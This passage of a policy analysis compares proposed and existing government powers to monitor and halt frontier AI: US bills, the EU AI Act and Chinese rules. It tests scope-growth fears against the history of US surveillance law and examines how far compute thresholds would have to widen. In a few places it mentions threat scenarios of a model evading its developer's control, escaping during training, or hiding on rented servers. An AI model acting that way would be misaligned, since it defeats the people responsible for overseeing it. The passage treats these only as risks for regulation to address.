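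The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force led by the Director of National Intelligence, follows up on the accord. On 3 December, its chairs and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. The deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

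A company that misses a deadline breaks no law. The Director coordinates intelligence agencies and has no general authority to regulate private firms, so the Force cannot stop anything by itself. The choice of leader still matters because it gives intelligence officials two central jobs in federal AI oversight, with the NSA designating covered models and the Director overseeing the accord. Their agencies habitually work in secret, and the law often requires them to. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the accord binding. If it does, Congress would have to decide whether to give those officials enforcement powers as well.

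### Kill switches

The press gave the House "kill switch" bill of July its nickname, which could describe either of two provisions. One is a requirement that developers be able to shut down their own models, which gives officials little new power. The other is a halting order, which lets an official shut down someone else's model. Judging such a bill requires checking who the text authorizes to order a shutdown and whether a court must agree.

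The Senate had several proposals of its own by September. In *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026), Stanciuc listed Kennedy's bill beside a safety bill from Josh Hawley and Sanders's ban, and found no timetable for a vote on any of them. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), negotiators were also working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Overriding state laws would remove a burden on business, but it would also remove a check, since state attorneys general don't answer to the president.

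### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. *Congress moves at tech pace* traces it to a 269-page discussion draft that appeared seven weeks earlier. Trahan has since revised the bill, but the July text shows how much a bill's details can limit the powers it grants.

In the U.S. House of Representatives' text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example would need about 116 days at full speed to get there. Heavier duties depend on money as well as compute:

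| Developer | Revenue over three years | Spending on AI development over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | No minimum |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

A new under secretary in the Commerce Department could raise these thresholds but not lower them, so an official who wanted to cover smaller developers would have to go back to Congress. This removes one obvious way to expand the law's scope, but it also means the under secretary could not cover a small company that used better methods to train a dangerous model with 10^25 operations.

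The under secretary would receive a lot of information about frontier developers. All of them would have to report a critical safety incident, such as stolen weights or loss of control of a model, within 72 hours. Large frontier developers would also send summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Very large ones would have to hire a private "independent verification organisation", which the under secretary would license and which would report at least twice a year.

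These verifiers could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The access clause lets a developer set rules to protect its trade secrets and confidential business information, but it doesn't mention users' conversations. A verifier could need some of those conversations to check how people misuse a model, so a law aimed at a few companies could also expose the public.

The July text generally leaves it to the courts to compel developers. A large developer would have to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before building or operating a frontier model, but this is closer to registering a car than to getting a drug approved. If a developer broke the reporting rules, the Attorney General and any state attorneys general who opted in could sue for up to $1 million per violation per day or ask a judge for an injunction. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an op-ed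 in the Washington Examiner, describes a similar design for releases, in which an attorney general can ask a court to block a product that a verifier finds too dangerous.

The evidence would have to concern a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve specified conduct, such as a model helping with a weapon or evading its developer's control. Developers pass if the model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. This standard has substance but leaves room for judgment, because there is no agreed way to weigh benefits such as better medicines against a small chance of a massacre.

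Two other provisions affect the risk of capture. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the under secretary, who would license the verifiers and could revoke their licences. A president who controlled the department could therefore influence who counts as independent, although the text lists the findings that require revocation. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes the "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so the public would learn little from the verifiers' assessments about the danger that the government might misuse a model.

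The text limits secrecy better than the June order does. Developers could redact their reports to protect trade secrets or national security, but they would have to describe and justify what they removed and give the under secretary the full version. The under secretary would make rules through the normal public notice and comment process, from which export controls are exempt.

Hashim and colleagues call the revised FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of three bills now before Congress, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally backed the new version.

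### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Hashim and colleagues describe it as full licensing, in which a developer would need approval from a new regulator in the Commerce Department before releasing an advanced model, and private verifiers would assess the model. Under a court-based system, a release goes ahead unless the government persuades a judge to stop it, whereas under licensing an official can stop a release by leaving the application unanswered. How much power this gives officials would depend largely on whether silence counts as approval after a deadline, and on whether a refusal must include reasons.

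The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, goes furthest. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any use, even internal use. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could limit how fast a model's capabilities grow or how many resources go into developing it. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

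That power addresses the risk of takeover better than a rule about releases, because a model can escape before its developer releases it. It is also the most intrusive power in the three bills. Officials who can set the pace of research at every leading company can decide which of them falls behind, and an administration could reward a friendly firm without ordering a halt.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises "targeted emergency authority" for a "serious and immediate danger" and mentions due process. The timetable could weaken that promise. Hashim and colleagues report that the Secretary could issue halting orders almost immediately, while most other measures would start after 18 months. Unless the safeguards took effect with the halting power, the Secretary could be stopping models for a year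 and a half before the system meant to supply the evidence was ready.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so a captured federal agency would not be the only regulator. One industry proposal might instead narrow the government's options. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), Hashim wrote that a leaked draft Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. That is not necessarily a defect when the concern is lock-in, but a company has an obvious interest in proposing it.

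### The European Commission

The European Union's AI Act is already law, and the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The Commission can raise or lower the AI Act's threshold.

The Commission can demand documents and test a model through the provider's interface or by examining source code. It can tell a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission's clearest powers begin at release, which may be too late for a model that escapes during training.

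Under the Act, the Commission can require measures against a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A recall, the most drastic step, only has to be "necessary and appropriate", and it has no fixed end date.

European and foreign companies have the same route of appeal. The Commission must state its reasons and normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is urgent. EU judges can annul its decisions and cancel, lower or raise a fine. A decision stays in force during an appeal unless the court suspends it. The Commission has no police force, and it depends on 27 governments that no single party controls. It would be much harder to capture than one national ministry.

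### China

China's regulators hold similar powers, which courts and newspapers there cannot check. The country's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers of public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and file with regulators. Regulators can ask where a model's training data came from and how its algorithm works. Providers must act against users who break the law, for instance by suspending them, and must keep records and report those users to the authorities. For serious violations, regulators can order a provider to suspend the service.

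The grounds are very broad because the measures require content to reflect "core socialist values" and forbid incitement to subvert state power. A company can ask for a review or sue, but Chinese courts operate under Communist Party leadership, and no independent newspaper can investigate why a service disappeared. These rules were written to control content, not to prevent an AI takeover. More recent plans add that purpose. For example, a national AI safety framework from September 2025 lists loss of human control among the risks, though it is guidance and not law.

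The Chinese Communist Party could already monitor users and shut down services before it took an interest in runaway AI. New authority to order AI halted might therefore add little to its power at home, but the same wording in a democracy could give the government a power it never had.

### The answers side by side

A dash in the table means that the orders, bills and accounts discussed above leave the question open.

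| Measure | See | Stop | Who decides | Evidence | Duration | Appeal | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June order | Models that developers volunteer | Nothing | NSA director designates models | Classified cyber tests | No end date | No enforceable rights | High |
| Export letter to Anthropic | Nothing new | Access by foreign nationals | Commerce Secretary | No reasons given | "Until further notice"; 18 days in practice | Very limited | Private letter |
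| September accord | What companies choose to share | Nothing | Companies, with the Force | — | — | No order to appeal | — |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Risk and incident reports | Unlawful conduct, through a court | Under secretary; judges | Benefits against catastrophic risk | Up to the judge | Courts | Redactions need reasons |
| MONITOR Act | Verifiers' findings | Release | Commerce regulator | — | — | — | — |
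| SAFE AI Act | Models inside companies | Release; growth in capabilities | Commerce Secretary; CAISI | "Serious and immediate danger" in an emergency | — | "Due process", no details | — |
| EU AI Act | Documents, models, source code | Availability in the EU | Commission | "Necessary and appropriate" for a recall | No end date | EU courts | Protects trade secrets |
| China's 2023 measures | Data, algorithms, reported users | Public services | Several state agencies | Broad content rules | No end date | Courts under Party leadership | High |

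The column on duration has the most serious gaps. The strongest American proposals would let an official halt a model, but neither the SAFE AI Act's sponsors nor Hashim and colleagues mention an expiry date for such an order. It is also unclear who would hear an appeal, how quickly, and whether the company could see the evidence first.

It is also unclear what would happen to the export power if Congress passed a careful licensing law. If the law left the Commerce Secretary free to send another "is informed" letter, an official who found the new procedure too slow could bypass it.

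## Testing for scope growth against the record of counterterrorism surveillance

The Commerce Secretary's letter to Anthropic stretched an export power for 18 days. That case is too short and too recent to show how often powers spread or whether they shrink again. The surveillance powers that governments gained after the attacks of 11 September 2001 are a better test of scope growth, because officials have used them for a quarter of a century and have declassified much of the record.

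### How Section 215 came to cover nearly every phone call

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed in October 2001, let the US government obtain business records. Within five years, the government was using it to collect records of nearly all the phone calls Americans made. The fullest public account of this change is the *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent, bipartisan federal agency that had access to classified documents.

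The power was narrow at first. A 1998 law let the FBI ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a panel of federal judges that meets in secret, for records from four kinds of business: transport companies, hotels, storage facilities and vehicle rental firms. The FBI had to give specific facts suggesting that the person in the records was a foreign power or its agent. Section 215 removed both limits. The FBI could now demand "any tangible things" from anyone, and only had to specify that it wanted them for an authorised investigation.

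Meanwhile the NSA was already collecting phone metadata in bulk without a court order. This metadata showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. President George W. Bush had secretly authorised the collection in October 2001, on the finding that an extraordinary emergency existed. He renewed the authorisation every month or two for years, each time finding that the emergency continued. The inspectors general of five agencies and departments later concluded that the programme had become "a permanent surveillance tool".

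In 2004, after a dispute among its own lawyers, the government asked the secret court to approve a similar programme for internet metadata. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly accepted that only a very small part of the data would concern terrorists, but held that all of it was relevant to an investigation because analysts needed the whole collection to find that part. She did limit the collection to channels relatively likely to carry messages of interest.

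Phone companies began to worry in December 2005, when the *New York Times* exposed another part of Bush's programme. The government then sought a court order to compel them to keep handing over records, and settled on Section 215 as the basis for it. Congress had just tightened that section in March 2006 by requiring the FBI to show reasonable grounds to believe that the records were "relevant to an authorized investigation". Government lawyers used this new restriction to justify collecting everything. They wrote that terrorists' calls were hidden among billions of others and that analysts could find them only by tracing connections through a complete archive, so every record was relevant.

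This reasoning would apply equally to phone calls, bank transfers and the movements of every car. As the government's search software improved, more data would count as relevant. The Board called this interpretation circular and "unlimited in scope".

Judge Malcolm Howard approved the application on 24 May 2006. His ten-page order included no opinion explaining it, and no judge on the court set out the legal reasoning for the phone programme until August 2013. The government's memorandum had omitted two points of law, and no opposing lawyer was there to raise them. Section 215 lets the FBI, not the NSA, receive records. Another statute forbids phone companies to share customer records except in listed circumstances, which do not include Section 215 orders.

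Section 215 also had a sunset clause, a provision that ends a power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. As its drafters intended, the clause forced Congress to debate the section in 2005 and 2006. But the plan to use the section for bulk collection was secret, so the public debate left out the most important fact.

The court did limit searches. Analysts could start only from a number for which they had a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to terrorism. From there they could go out three "hops", first to that number's contacts, then to the contacts of those contacts, and then one step further. If each phone has 100 contacts and none overlap, three hops take in 100 + 10,000 + 1,000,000 numbers, or just over a million for one suspect. Two hops would take in about 10,000.

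### What the Board found about usefulness and misuse

Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about the programme, and *The Guardian* published the first story on 5 June 2013. The Oversight Board then reviewed the programme and could not identify a single case involving a threat to the United States in which the collection had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect. He was not planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway.

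A tool against rare disasters can be worth having even if it goes unused for years, so a short list of successes does not prove the programme worthless. The Board also found that where the records did help, they mostly duplicated what the FBI was already gathering by ordinary means, which is a stronger objection to the programme.

The Board also concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. It reasoned that the records had no connection to any specific investigation when the NSA collected them, and that the companies had to supply new records every day rather than hand over existing ones. Two of the five members dissented from the Board's recommendation to end the programme.

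The Board saw no evidence that anyone had deliberately misused the system, but the NSA had broken the court's rules every day for more than two years. Before the court had any role, the agency had built an "alert list" that checked incoming phone records against numbers of interest, and it kept the list running after the court imposed its rules. By January 2009 the list held nearly 18,000 numbers, fewer than 2,000 of which had passed the suspicion test. The NSA told the court that it had thought the rules covered only "archived" data. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this explanation "strains credulity". The agency's director admitted that no single person had fully understood how the system worked. Scope can grow in this way without an ambitious official if nobody checks old software against a new rule.

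### How courts and Congress cut Section 215 back

Common Dreams (2015) reported in February 2015 that the government had still not ended the programme, more than a year after the Board recommended doing so, although President Barack Obama could have stopped the collection himself.

A federal appeals court in New York ruled in *ACLU v. Clapper* in May 2015 that Section 215 had never authorised bulk collection, but it did not decide whether the programme was constitutional. That August an appeals court in Washington lifted an order against the programme in another case, because the plaintiffs had not adequately shown that the NSA had taken their own records. Secrecy made that very hard to show. In 2020, almost five years after the programme ended, an appeals court in California ruled in the case of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver whom officials had presented as the programme's success.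 The court held that the collection had been illegal and might well have been unconstitutional, but it upheld his conviction for sending money to a Somali terrorist group.

Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records with the USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015, which left the records with the phone companies and allowed the secret surveillance court to hear from outside experts. According to a later report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the government could still get a court order for call records "on a daily basis", followed by a second set of records based on the first (two "hops"). In 2017 the NSA received more than 500 million call records, including duplicates, from orders aimed at 40 targets. In 2018 it deleted everything it had collected under the new law because some companies had sent records it had no right to hold, and in 2019 it stopped using the power.

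Section 215 expired in March 2020, when the House, the Senate and President Trump failed to agree on a renewal. The law reverted to its 1998 text, which covers four kinds of business, although the broader version still applies to investigations that began before the deadline. This fits poorly with the idea of a ratchet, the claim that state power grows in a crisis and does not fully recede afterwards, because most of this power did lapse after 18 years, at least on paper.

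The government still obtains a lot of business records under that part of the law. In 2025 it received 268,369 unique identifiers, such as phone numbers and email addresses, up from 63,260 the year before, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). One person can have several identifiers, so neither figure is a count of people.

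### Section 702 and the FBI's searches for Americans

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, covers the content of messages as well as metadata. It allows intelligence agencies to target foreigners abroad without a court order for each one, and to compel American communications companies to help. The secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the general procedures once a year. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, 30% more than two years earlier.

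No agency may target an American under Section 702, but when an American writes to a target, the agency collects that message too. The FBI can then search the messages it receives for an American's name or email address without a warrant. A power over foreigners abroad has in this way become a source for investigations at home. The FBI receives data on only about 3% of the targets, but it used to search that data very often:

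| Twelve months to the end of November | FBI searches for Americans' data |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

These figures count each search term once, however often agents used it. Nextgov's *FBI Ran Over 3 Million Searches on Americans' Electronic Data* (2022) reported the first published estimate for 2021, about 3.4 million, which included repeats. An Associated Press story in Newsday traces much of that year's spike to one investigation of attempted cyber attacks on critical infrastructure. But Fox News reported that US officials testified that up to 30% of the searches were "in error", which would be up to about a million.

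Some of the improper searches were political. In an opinion made public in 2023, the court described a search for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, only eight of whom had sufficient ties to foreign influence activities. Agents had also looked up 133 people arrested around the time of the protests over the killing of George Floyd, as well as people suspected of taking part in the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. The targets were on both sides of American politics, which suggests careless or overeager agents more than an FBI captured by one faction, though such a faction would have found the same searches very useful.

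A small software change seems to have greatly reduced the numbers. According to the Department of Justice, FBI systems used to include Section 702 data in every search by default, and agents now have to opt in. The department also credits new training and a requirement for approval before certain searches. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) gives a compliance rate of 98.9% for the searches that government lawyers reviewed. Applied to all 7,413 searches in 2025, that rate would mean about 80 violations. The government is assessing its own compliance, but even a violation rate several times higher would be a vast improvement on 2021.

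### One law that narrowed and widened the same power

Congress renewed Section 702 for two years in April 2024. A proposal to require a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans failed in the House on a tied vote of 212 to 212, according to the email company Proton. The renewal did write the FBI's reforms into law. Agents now need a written justification and approval from a supervisor or lawyer, and the Justice Department must audit every search within 180 days. The law also banned most searches meant only to find evidence of a crime.

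Congress also widened the power in two other ways. It added the international drug trade to the definition of foreign intelligence, and it extended the duty to cooperate to almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. The extended duty covers data centres but exempts hotels, homes and restaurants. The Justice Department promised to use the new wording only for the type of provider that had prompted it, but a later administration could drop that promise.

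In February 2025, the secret court rejected the first application to use Section 702 against drug trafficking because it wanted the NSA and the CIA to adopt a stricter test for information about Americans. The government amended its procedures, and the court approved them on 9 April (Office of the Director of National Intelligence). The court improved the terms of the expansion but could not have refused it altogether, because Congress had authorised it.

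Proton argues that Section 702 has grown under every administration, with each party defending it in office and objecting in opposition. Proton sells encrypted email, so it benefits from fear of surveillance. The growth in the number of targets and the list of permitted subjects does support its argument. But FBI searches fell steeply, which shows that one part of a power can shrink while another grows.

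### The missed deadline of 2026

The two-year renewal was due to end in April 2026, which gave Congress a chance to take an active part in oversight (Brookings, *A key intelligence law expires in April*, 2026). Republican leaders failed to pass either a five-year renewal or the 18-month one that Trump wanted, and settled for an extension to 30 April (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days*, 2026). On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal with heavier penalties for abuse (ABC News, *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate*, 2026). The next day both chambers agreed to only six more weeks (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers*, 2026).

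Section 702 lapsed on 12 June, when Congress missed the renewal deadline for the first time in nearly two decades. States Newsroom's *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* (2026) linked the failure to mistrust of the administration on national security.

Collection continued after Section 702 expired because the secret court had approved another year of surveillance in March, and under the 2008 law such approvals stay in force after the section expires. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the court can still hold a company in contempt for refusing to cooperate. The anoni.net community's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives the approval's last day as 17 March 2027, nine months after the sunset. After that, the government would generally need an order for each target, with evidence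 that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

Six days before the lapse, two Republican committee chairmen urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have an executive order drafted "if necessary" to fill the gap. Such an order would return part of the system to its state in October 2001, when the president alone authorised surveillance. Secrecy again affected the debate. The court's March opinion was still classified in late April, when the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee asked for its release to inform the vote, according to a copy of the Senate record on congress.wiki (2026). It was still unpublished in early December, while officials were pressing Congress to restore the power.

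They may well succeed, because Section 702 appears to be far more useful than the phone records were. Michigan Public (2026) reports the government's claim that over 60% of the president's daily briefing draws on it. Nobody outside government can check what the briefings would have contained without it, but few officials ever made such a claim for Section 215. Congress found it easy to give up a power that did little, but a monitoring power that caught dangerous AI systems would be much harder to end.

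### Terrorism powers in drug cases and school admissions

Section 213 of the Patriot Act covers delayed-notice warrants, which let police search a home and tell the owner weeks later. In the year to September 2013, the federal courts counted 11,129 requests for such warrants and extensions. Of these, 51 (about 0.5%) concerned terrorism and 9,401 concerned drugs.

The figure is weaker evidence of scope growth than it seems, because Section 213 applied to federal crimes in general from the start, and some courts had allowed similar searches before 2001. Congress passed an ordinary police power in a terrorism bill, and the police used it for ordinary police work. The law's text was broader than the counterterrorism purpose presented to the public.

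Something similar happened in Britain. The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 predates the September 11 attacks, but ministers often defended it as a tool against terrorism and serious crime. It also allowed local councils to watch people covertly to prevent crime or disorder, and councils used it against litterers and people whose dogs fouled public places. In 2008, officials from Poole council followed Jenny Paton and her family for about three weeks to check whether they lived in the catchment area of a popular school. A tribunal ruled in 2010 that the surveillance was unlawful. Since 2012, councils have needed a magistrate's approval for covert surveillance and can use it only for offences punishable by at least six months in prison, with a few exceptions such as selling alcohol to children.

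### The Church Committee and the reforms of 1978

The secret court that approved bulk collection was itself created as a reform. In 1975 the US Senate set up a committee under Frank Church to investigate the intelligence agencies. It found that three telegraph companies had been giving the NSA and its predecessors copies of international telegrams since 1945. At first the agencies sought foreign governments' messages, but they later searched the telegrams for the names of American citizens, including opponents of the Vietnam War. The FBI had tried to break up lawful political groups, and it had sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself.

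Both houses of Congress then created permanent intelligence committees. Until then, presidents had approved national security wiretaps on their own authority, but the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 required them to go to a court. For 26 years the court dealt with individual requests, each about a particular person, place or account. Former judges told the Oversight Board that they had been comfortable hearing only the government's side in such cases, but would have benefited from opposing arguments when the government asked them to approve whole programmes. The court was using a procedure suited to individual requests to review these programmes, and Congress did not adjust it until 2015.

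### Scope growth without lock-in

All of these powers reached people or purposes that the public did not expect when the powers began. They do not show that every power spreads, because these cases are famous partly for having spread, and nobody has counted the powers that stayed within their limits. Still, a drafter would be unwise to assume that scope growth is unlikely. Raising its illustrative probability from 0.5 to 0.8 would raise the probability of the whole chain from 0.005 to 0.008.

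The record gives much less support to fears of lock-in. The American presidency passed from one party to the other in 2009, 2017, 2021 and 2025, and British governments lost power in 2010 and 2024. Nobody used these surveillance systems to prevent those changes. Parliament also restricted surveillance by local councils, and Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records and let Section 215 expire.

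That is reassuring about these two countries, but it cannot establish that the risk is small. Two countries over 25 years make 50 country-years without lock-in. Even if the annual risk in each country were 5.8%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no lock-in over that period (0.942^50 ≈ 0.05). Nobody believes the risk is that high, but the calculation shows how little a short run of good outcomes can rule out.

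The corrections also depended on strong courts and a free press, which both countries have. Bulk phone collection ran in secret for almost 12 years and ended about two and a half years after Snowden's leak. The telegram programme lasted 30 years and ended as the Senate began to investigate. In Xinjiang, where nobody could publish such a leak or challenge the surveillance in court, the Chinese government justified mass surveillance and the detention of perhaps a million Uyghurs and other Muslims as a response to terrorism. The Communist Party already held power there, and surveillance made resistance far more difficult.

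### Where the comparison with AI fails

Counterterrorism officials want data on the whole population because anyone in it could be the person they are looking for. Only a few companies develop frontier models, and regulators already know which ones. Requiring only those companies to report their training runs has little in common with the bulk collection of phone records under Section 215.

But the number of companies that receive an order is a poor guide to the number of people it affects. The phone orders went to a few companies but covered most Americans, and the telegram programme needed only three companies. An order's effect depends on what data the company holds, and a chatbot's logs may contain its users' illnesses, debts and political opinions.

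AI companies might also resist more than phone companies did. They have money and lawyers, and an order that delays a model costs them sales, while handing over call records cost the phone companies little. By August 2013, no phone company had challenged a bulk order before the secret court. But Anthropic did not sue over the export letter either, so the difference may be smaller than it seems.

The history of Sections 215 and 702 is good evidence about reporting duties and access to records, but it provides little evidence about how a power to shut down AI services would spread, because surveillance powers let officials gather information without letting them stop an activity.

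The comparison becomes much closer if officials have to search for a dangerous system without knowing where it is. An escaped model might be running on servers rented under a false name, among the work of millions of honest customers. An agency could then argue, as government lawyers did in 2006, that it must examine every program to find the dangerous one, and that every customer's records are therefore relevant.

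## Working out how far compute controls would have to spread

Compute controls can stay narrow only while training a dangerous model takes more chips than anyone could easily hide. As training methods improve and that number falls, they may have to widen to remain effective, eventually covering small firms, university departments and some private homes.

### Six instruments and the people they touch

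A chip register records who owns which AI chips and where they are. It affects chip makers, dealers and data centre owners. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of the advanced chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. A register limited to data centre AI chips would leave out phones, laptops and cars.

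Export licences require a seller to get permission before sending chips abroad. They restrict manufacturers and foreign buyers, but enforcement can reach further, because finding smuggled chips means investigating resellers and repair shops as well as exporters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have been smuggled into China. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip that cost about $30,000 in 2025.

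Lawmakers can require developers to report training above a compute threshold, and can also require cloud companies to check who their biggest customers are. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues estimated that renting enough compute for 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million, which no individual, university lab or start-up would spend.

Location checks make a chip report where it is after the sale, so they affect every later owner for as long as the chip works. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) combines them with a global register, export controls and limits on chip production in a plan for a "Compute Pause Button". The plan also caps the size of training runs. Building such a cap into the hardware, instead of only setting it in law, affects everyone who buys the chip and not just developers who want to exceed the cap.

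Bans on research forbid people to develop or publish certain methods, whatever computers they own. They reach scientists, students, teachers and publishers.

### Hanson's argument that the controls must keep growing

In *AI Pause Regs Look Risky*, a September 2026 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues that a regime meant to control AI of a given power would have to expand quickly and "without obvious limit". He writes that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen roughly tenfold a year over the past four years, with a plausible range of 3- to 30-fold. As the price falls, more countries, companies and other organisations can afford a model that powerful, and the regulator has to cover them all.

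Suppose a capability costs $1 billion today:

| | Falls 3× a year | Falls 10× a year | Falls 30× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one year | $333 million | $100 million | $33 million |
| After two years | $111 million | $10 million | $1.1 million |
| After three years | $37 million | $1 million | $37,000 |

After three years, the regulator would still be dealing with well-funded companies at the slowest rate. At the middle rate it would have to consider any medium-sized business, and at the fastest, anyone who could buy a new car. The price would fall to $10,000, which a determined hobbyist might pay, after about ten and a half years at the slowest rate, five at the middle rate and three and a half at the fastest. A legislature would have time to reconsider at the slowest rate but perhaps not at the fastest.

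Hanson gives other reasons to expect the controls to spread. No clear line separates AI from other software, and people may learn to build powerful AI on ordinary hardware. Regulators often widen their scope even when technology and public opinion don't change. He also thinks the word "pause" is misleading, because nobody seems close to a dramatic improvement in controlling AI, so the rules could last as long as regulators stay worried. Since many countries would soon be able to build such systems, enforcement would in effect require a world government, the outcome Caplan feared most. Hanson accepts that a bad enough problem can justify damaging remedies, and says the key question is how bad the AI problem is.

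### Using a model and training one

Hanson's figure is for the price of using models, and other measurements support it. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on several tests fell five- to tenfold a year. The research group Epoch AI found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, and fell fastest in the most recent year it studied.

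But controls don't have to spread just because using a model gets cheaper. A customer who pays a company for answers never holds the model, and a regulator can reach millions of such customers through one supplier. The regulator has to regulate users directly only when they can run their own copy or train their own model. Their ability to run a copy depends mostly on whether someone has released the weights, while their ability to train a model depends on a different set of numbers.

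Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed to train a model to a given level falls tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests it might be sixtyfold. Chips also get cheaper. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute each year, so with Epoch AI's tenfold estimate, the cost of training to a given level falls about fifteenfold a year. At that rate, a $1 billion training run would cost about $300,000 after three years. It would cost about $37 million using the low end of Epoch AI's range, or $2,400 using the high end.

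So Hanson's conclusion holds for training as well as use, and the best guess is that the cost falls even faster than he assumes. But the uncertainty is enormous. Epoch AI itself calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", since companies rarely reveal how much compute they used. These calculations also leave out staff, data and failed experiments.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a better reason to doubt that small developers will catch up so quickly. It presents evidence that much of the measured improvement in algorithms depends on training at a large scale. In one comparison, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A developer with a small budget would therefore see slower progress than the headline rate.

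Epoch AI thinks better data also explains much of the progress, and large models now produce some of that data. DistilBERT, an early small model, kept 97% of a bigger model's ability with 3% of the training compute because it learned from the bigger model. Small developers who work this way need a leading developer's model to learn from. If a treaty stopped the leading developers, the compute needed to reach a given ability would probably fall more slowly than it does now, but nobody has tested this.

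### The draft treaty and its thresholds

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that considers catastrophe the most likely result of building superhuman AI with current methods. They published their draft treaty in November 2025, and MIRI was still promoting it the following May in its *Summary* (2026).

The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and the developer would have to show its code and data to the treaty's technical staff. Any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a declared, monitored facility. The chips' owner could keep them and use them remotely. Governments would have 120 days to register these clusters and would update the register every 90 days.

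The table compares these lines with two from current law and proposals. The costs are based on a chip that performs 10^15 useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour.

| Line | Operations | Effect above the line | Rental cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | 10^26 | Reporting and related duties | $83 million |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumed systemic risk, with extra duties | $8.3 million |
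| Draft treaty, upper line | 10^24 | Ban | $830,000 |
| Draft treaty, lower line | 10^22 | Inspectors must approve | $8,300 |

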